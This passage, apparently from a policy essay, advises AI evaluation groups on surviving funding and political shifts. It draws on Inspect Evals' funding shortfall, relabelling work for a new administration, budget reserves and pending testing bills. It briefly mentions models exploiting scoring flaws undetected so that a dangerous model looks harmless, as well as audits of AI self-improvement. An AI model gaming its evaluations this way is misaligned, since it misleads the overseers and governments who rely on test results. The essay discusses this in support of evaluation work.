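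That left Arcadia with about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer most bug reports and review new code promptly. It appealed for $50,000 to get through three months, and individuals who distribute donors' money on the site Manifund supplied it. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, argued that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

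Inspect Evals nearly lost most of its capacity because of an ordinary budget decision by the client that paid for most of it, not because a politician had turned against it. Other important users paid little or nothing. According to Arcadia, neglect can lead to tests that crash, tools that are set up wrongly, and models that exploit a scoring flaw without anyone noticing. Unlike a crash, a scoring error can go undetected and make a dangerous model look harmless in a government's report.

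The collection survived and more than doubled, from over 90 tests in September 2025 to over 200. By version 0.30.0, another nonprofit, Generality Labs, maintained it and accepted code only from approved contributors, according to the project's documentation (*inspect-evals 0.30.0*). This growth raises costs, because someone has to maintain every test. An individual contributor to Inspect has asked donors on Manifund for another $10,000 to cover the next month while looking for long-term funding.

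A widely used tool protects the work better than it protects the people who do it. It does not secure access to unreleased models or make a developer act on a bad result, both complaints made by critics of evaluation without legal backing. Building such a tool works best if the research group persuades its main users to share the cost before the group needs rescuing.

### Describing the work in terms the new government accepts

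In November 2024, after Trump's election, some AI safety strategists advised colleagues to build on interests they shared with a Republican administration. They expected national security, followed by economic competition, to dominate any American regulation of AI for four years. Suitable projects included keeping AI from helping people make weapons, stopping the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and protecting AI companies from theft. They thought the Defense Department might become an important ally because Republicans were less likely to cut its budget. They advised against projects that openly opposed the administration's interests, but they gave agreement with those interests moderate priority and did not tell anyone to give up safety research.

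Much of what the strategists predicted turned out to be right. The administration kept testing for cyber and weapons risks, and in 2026 it put the NSA in charge of its new benchmark. But the strategists were wrong to expect that revoking Biden's order would dismantle the US AI Safety Institute.

In January 2025, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a founder of Trustible, which helps organizations manage AI, also predicted that officials would worry less about bias and more about national security. He called the revocation of Biden's AI order mostly "window dressing" in Technical.ly's *Trump revokes Biden's AI order, but safety consortium won't yet dissolve*. That was a fair description for people who tested models' hacking skills, but people who tested for bias lost grants and partners.

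Under this strategy, a new label may gradually change the research. Comparing the subjects before and after the change of government shows that this happened to some of them.

| Subject | Terms officials accept | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | National security | Continued, with some of the same benchmarks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | National security; "demonstrable risks" | Continued |
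| Loss of human control | Control and reliability of AI systems | Left off the American list in June 2025; back in the action plan seven weeks later |
| Political slant | Chinese censorship and propaganda | Continued for Chinese models |
| Misinformation | None in Washington; "harmful manipulation" in the EU | NSF canceled grants; the EU pays for tests of manipulation |
| Discrimination | None in Washington; sociotechnical risk in the EU | Both institutes dropped it; the EU buys some work |

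Cyber testing changed least when the government changed. CAISI used the Cybench benchmark to assess a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 40.0 against 73.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Scores on the same tasks remain comparable even when a new government relabels the testing.

Work on political slant changed more. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The result is careful, and other researchers could test any model in several languages. But CAISI was looking for a foreign government's influence. A researcher studying whether an American chatbot favors one party could use the same method, but would find no federal agency commissioning the research.

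When a group redescribes its project for a new government, it can check whether three things stay the same: the tasks, the models it tests, and who can read the results. Rewriting the opening paragraph of a proposal to explain why cyber tests matter to the military changes none of them. Testing Chinese models instead of American ones changes the second, even if the tasks are identical. Changes in who can read the results are the easiest to overlook. The national security label helped American testing continue, but it also brought classified benchmarks and fewer public reports, so a group may keep its contract but no longer be able to share its results with the same readers.

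Official vocabulary can change quickly. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) now has a title that follows Trump's order, and it was last updated the day after he signed the order. The page still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards. There is no harm in using an official term in a form, but building a group's identity around one administration's language is riskier, because Democrats will run the congressional committees from January 2027, and their priorities include civil rights as well as security.

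Relabelling a project fails when officials object to its subject, as they did with the misinformation grants that NSF cancelled. Different titles would at best have delayed that decision. Researchers who disguise such a project also risk their reputation with every later government. People working on these subjects would do better to seek funding from a foreign client or a foundation, or to build a tool that companies need.

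### Several funders and a reserve

A group with several funders can lose one without closing. Coefficient Giving explains that the source of money also affects a group's influence. Conservative policy groups benefit from funders whom others recognize as conservative, and groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. This is another reason to avoid relying on a single funder, especially for evaluators who advise governments.

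If a research group accepts no more than half of its money from one foundation, every new dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from that foundation. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match. With a limit of 30%, each new dollar lets the group accept only 43 cents more (0.3 ÷ 0.7). When another funder leaves, a group that keeps to its limit also has to turn down some of the foundation's money, so it would be sensible to suspend the limit in a crisis.

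As an invented example, an evaluation group of ten people spends $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month, including computing and rent. In one version of its budget, a single government contract provides 60% of its income. In another, no funder provides more than 30%. In both cases, the group loses its largest funder without notice but keeps its other income. A six-month reserve would be $1.5 million.

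| | One contract pays 60% | No payer above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost each year | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Income left each month | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| Monthly shortfall with ten staff | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Time with ten staff, no reserve | None | None |
| Staff the remaining income supports | 4 | 7 |
| Time with ten staff, six-month reserve | 10 months | 20 months |
| Time with eight staff, six-month reserve | 15 months | 60 months |

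Without a reserve, neither version can pay everyone in the first month, but the mixed budget saves seven jobs instead of four. With a reserve, the mixed budget doubles the time the group has to find a new funder. In the last row, the group with the mixed budget cuts two jobs immediately, which reduces its shortfall from $75,000 to $25,000 a month and makes the reserve last five years. The calculation leaves out severance pay and assumes that costs fall in proportion to staff, so the real times would be somewhat shorter.

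One recent gap in American demand lasted just over 16 months, from the revocation of Biden's order to Trump's June 2026 order on testing. A group with the mixed budget and a reserve could have kept all ten people through that period, while a group that depended on one contract would have run out of money after ten months. Another gap, from Newsom's veto to the first Illinois audits, will last about 39 months, and only the mixed budget with eight staff would cover it. Even a group that survived the first gap might have found little work afterward, because Trump's order offered little to outside evaluators.

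The mixed budget is safe only if its funders decide separately. If two federal agencies each provide 30% and both cancel after the same election, the group loses 60% of its income and is in the same position as the group with one large contract. Counting the events that could cause funders to withdraw is therefore more useful than counting the funders.

A reserve is slow to build. If the group saved 5% of its budget each year, or $150,000, it would need ten years to reach $1.5 million, and it would have one fewer half-time researcher during that time. Many grants also pay only for specified work, so the group cannot save that money. A funder who wants an organization to keep operating after an election could therefore give money specifically for the reserve.

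More funders also mean more proposals, reports and meetings, which may take up nearly all of one person's time in a group of ten. AI developers are the richest potential funders, but *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that they can restrict an evaluator's access or end the arrangement. A group that accepts their money needs the 30% limit to protect its independence as well as its survival.

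### Keeping people and methods ready

Governments tend to ask for evaluation suddenly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that change can come as "punctuated equilibria", long quiet periods broken by short bursts of legislation. The openings in 2026 lasted 60 days for the agencies' benchmark and four weeks from the December meeting for the accord's outside auditors. A group that needed three months to recruit specialists would have missed both.

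Some openings for research in 2027 are already known. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by around the start of February, within 120 days of its creation on October 4. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress, as Lau and colleagues report. The caucus would benefit from people who can reconstruct what an AI agent did from its logs.

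Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors largely without people. Evaluators could start designing such an audit now, and the method would interest developers even if the bill failed, because they need to know what their own systems are doing.

Keeping specialists ready for a law is expensive. In the invented example, each one costs $300,000 a year, and companies can offer them more. Spare capacity is also easy to cut. Arcadia tried to keep some engineering time free because important users sometimes needed help within a day, but its smaller contract did not cover even routine maintenance. Groups can reduce the cost by putting specialists on paid work that uses the same skills, such as testing commercial AI agents, and by keeping written procedures that a new colleague can follow.

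Because benchmarks go out of date so fast, a research group should be able to produce new tasks quickly instead of storing old ones. Old results stay useful for longer, because evaluators can use them to show how fast AI abilities have grown.

Even well-prepared outside evaluators may find that a new law gives the testing to a government agency. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing them. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If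 Congress chose this approach, the strongest testing law in the country might create few jobs outside government. Evaluators preparing for it would need staff with security clearances or a partner that has them.

Preparation is safer when it suits several possible laws, as the makers of dry scrubbers learned. Skill in finding hidden weaknesses in a company's monitoring system would be more widely useful than a checklist written for one bill's definitions, because it would apply under the Illinois act, the EU's Code of Practice, the White House accord and most of the bills in Congress.

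### Questions to ask before starting

Researchers can test a project against these strategies before they write the proposal:

- Which document obliges the client to buy this work, and who can cancel it?
- Which single event would remove the most income, and how many months could the group then pay its staff?
- If a new government renamed the project, would the tasks, the tested models and the readers stay the same?
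- Does the contract let the group keep and publish its code, data and results if the client leaves?
- Who would use the result if the expected law never came?
- What would remain in five years?

The question about users needs a specific answer, such as a team at a named company that would run the test next month, rather than "policymakers." It also helps to ask separately whether those users would pay, since Inspect Evals had excellent users and still ran short of money. In 2024, someone planning audits for SB 1047 might have answered that developers' own safety staff would use the procedures for checking test records. Those procedures were worth building whether or not the bill became law, but the work of interpreting the bill's definition of critical harm had no user after the veto.

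Researchers should assume that a benchmark will be out of date in five years. A project can still leave behind software for making new tasks, a record of how earlier models performed, a published account of the method, and people who know how to do the work. A project that would leave only a score for a model nobody uses anymore is hard to justify as research, though a client may have good reason to buy it as a service.

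Sometimes nobody would use a project's result unless a proposed law passed. The project may still be worthwhile, because legislators are more willing to require a test that already exists, but its funder is betting that the law will pass. The group should say so in its proposal, estimate the chance of passage, and agree in advance on a date when it will stop or find another use for the work if the law has not passed.
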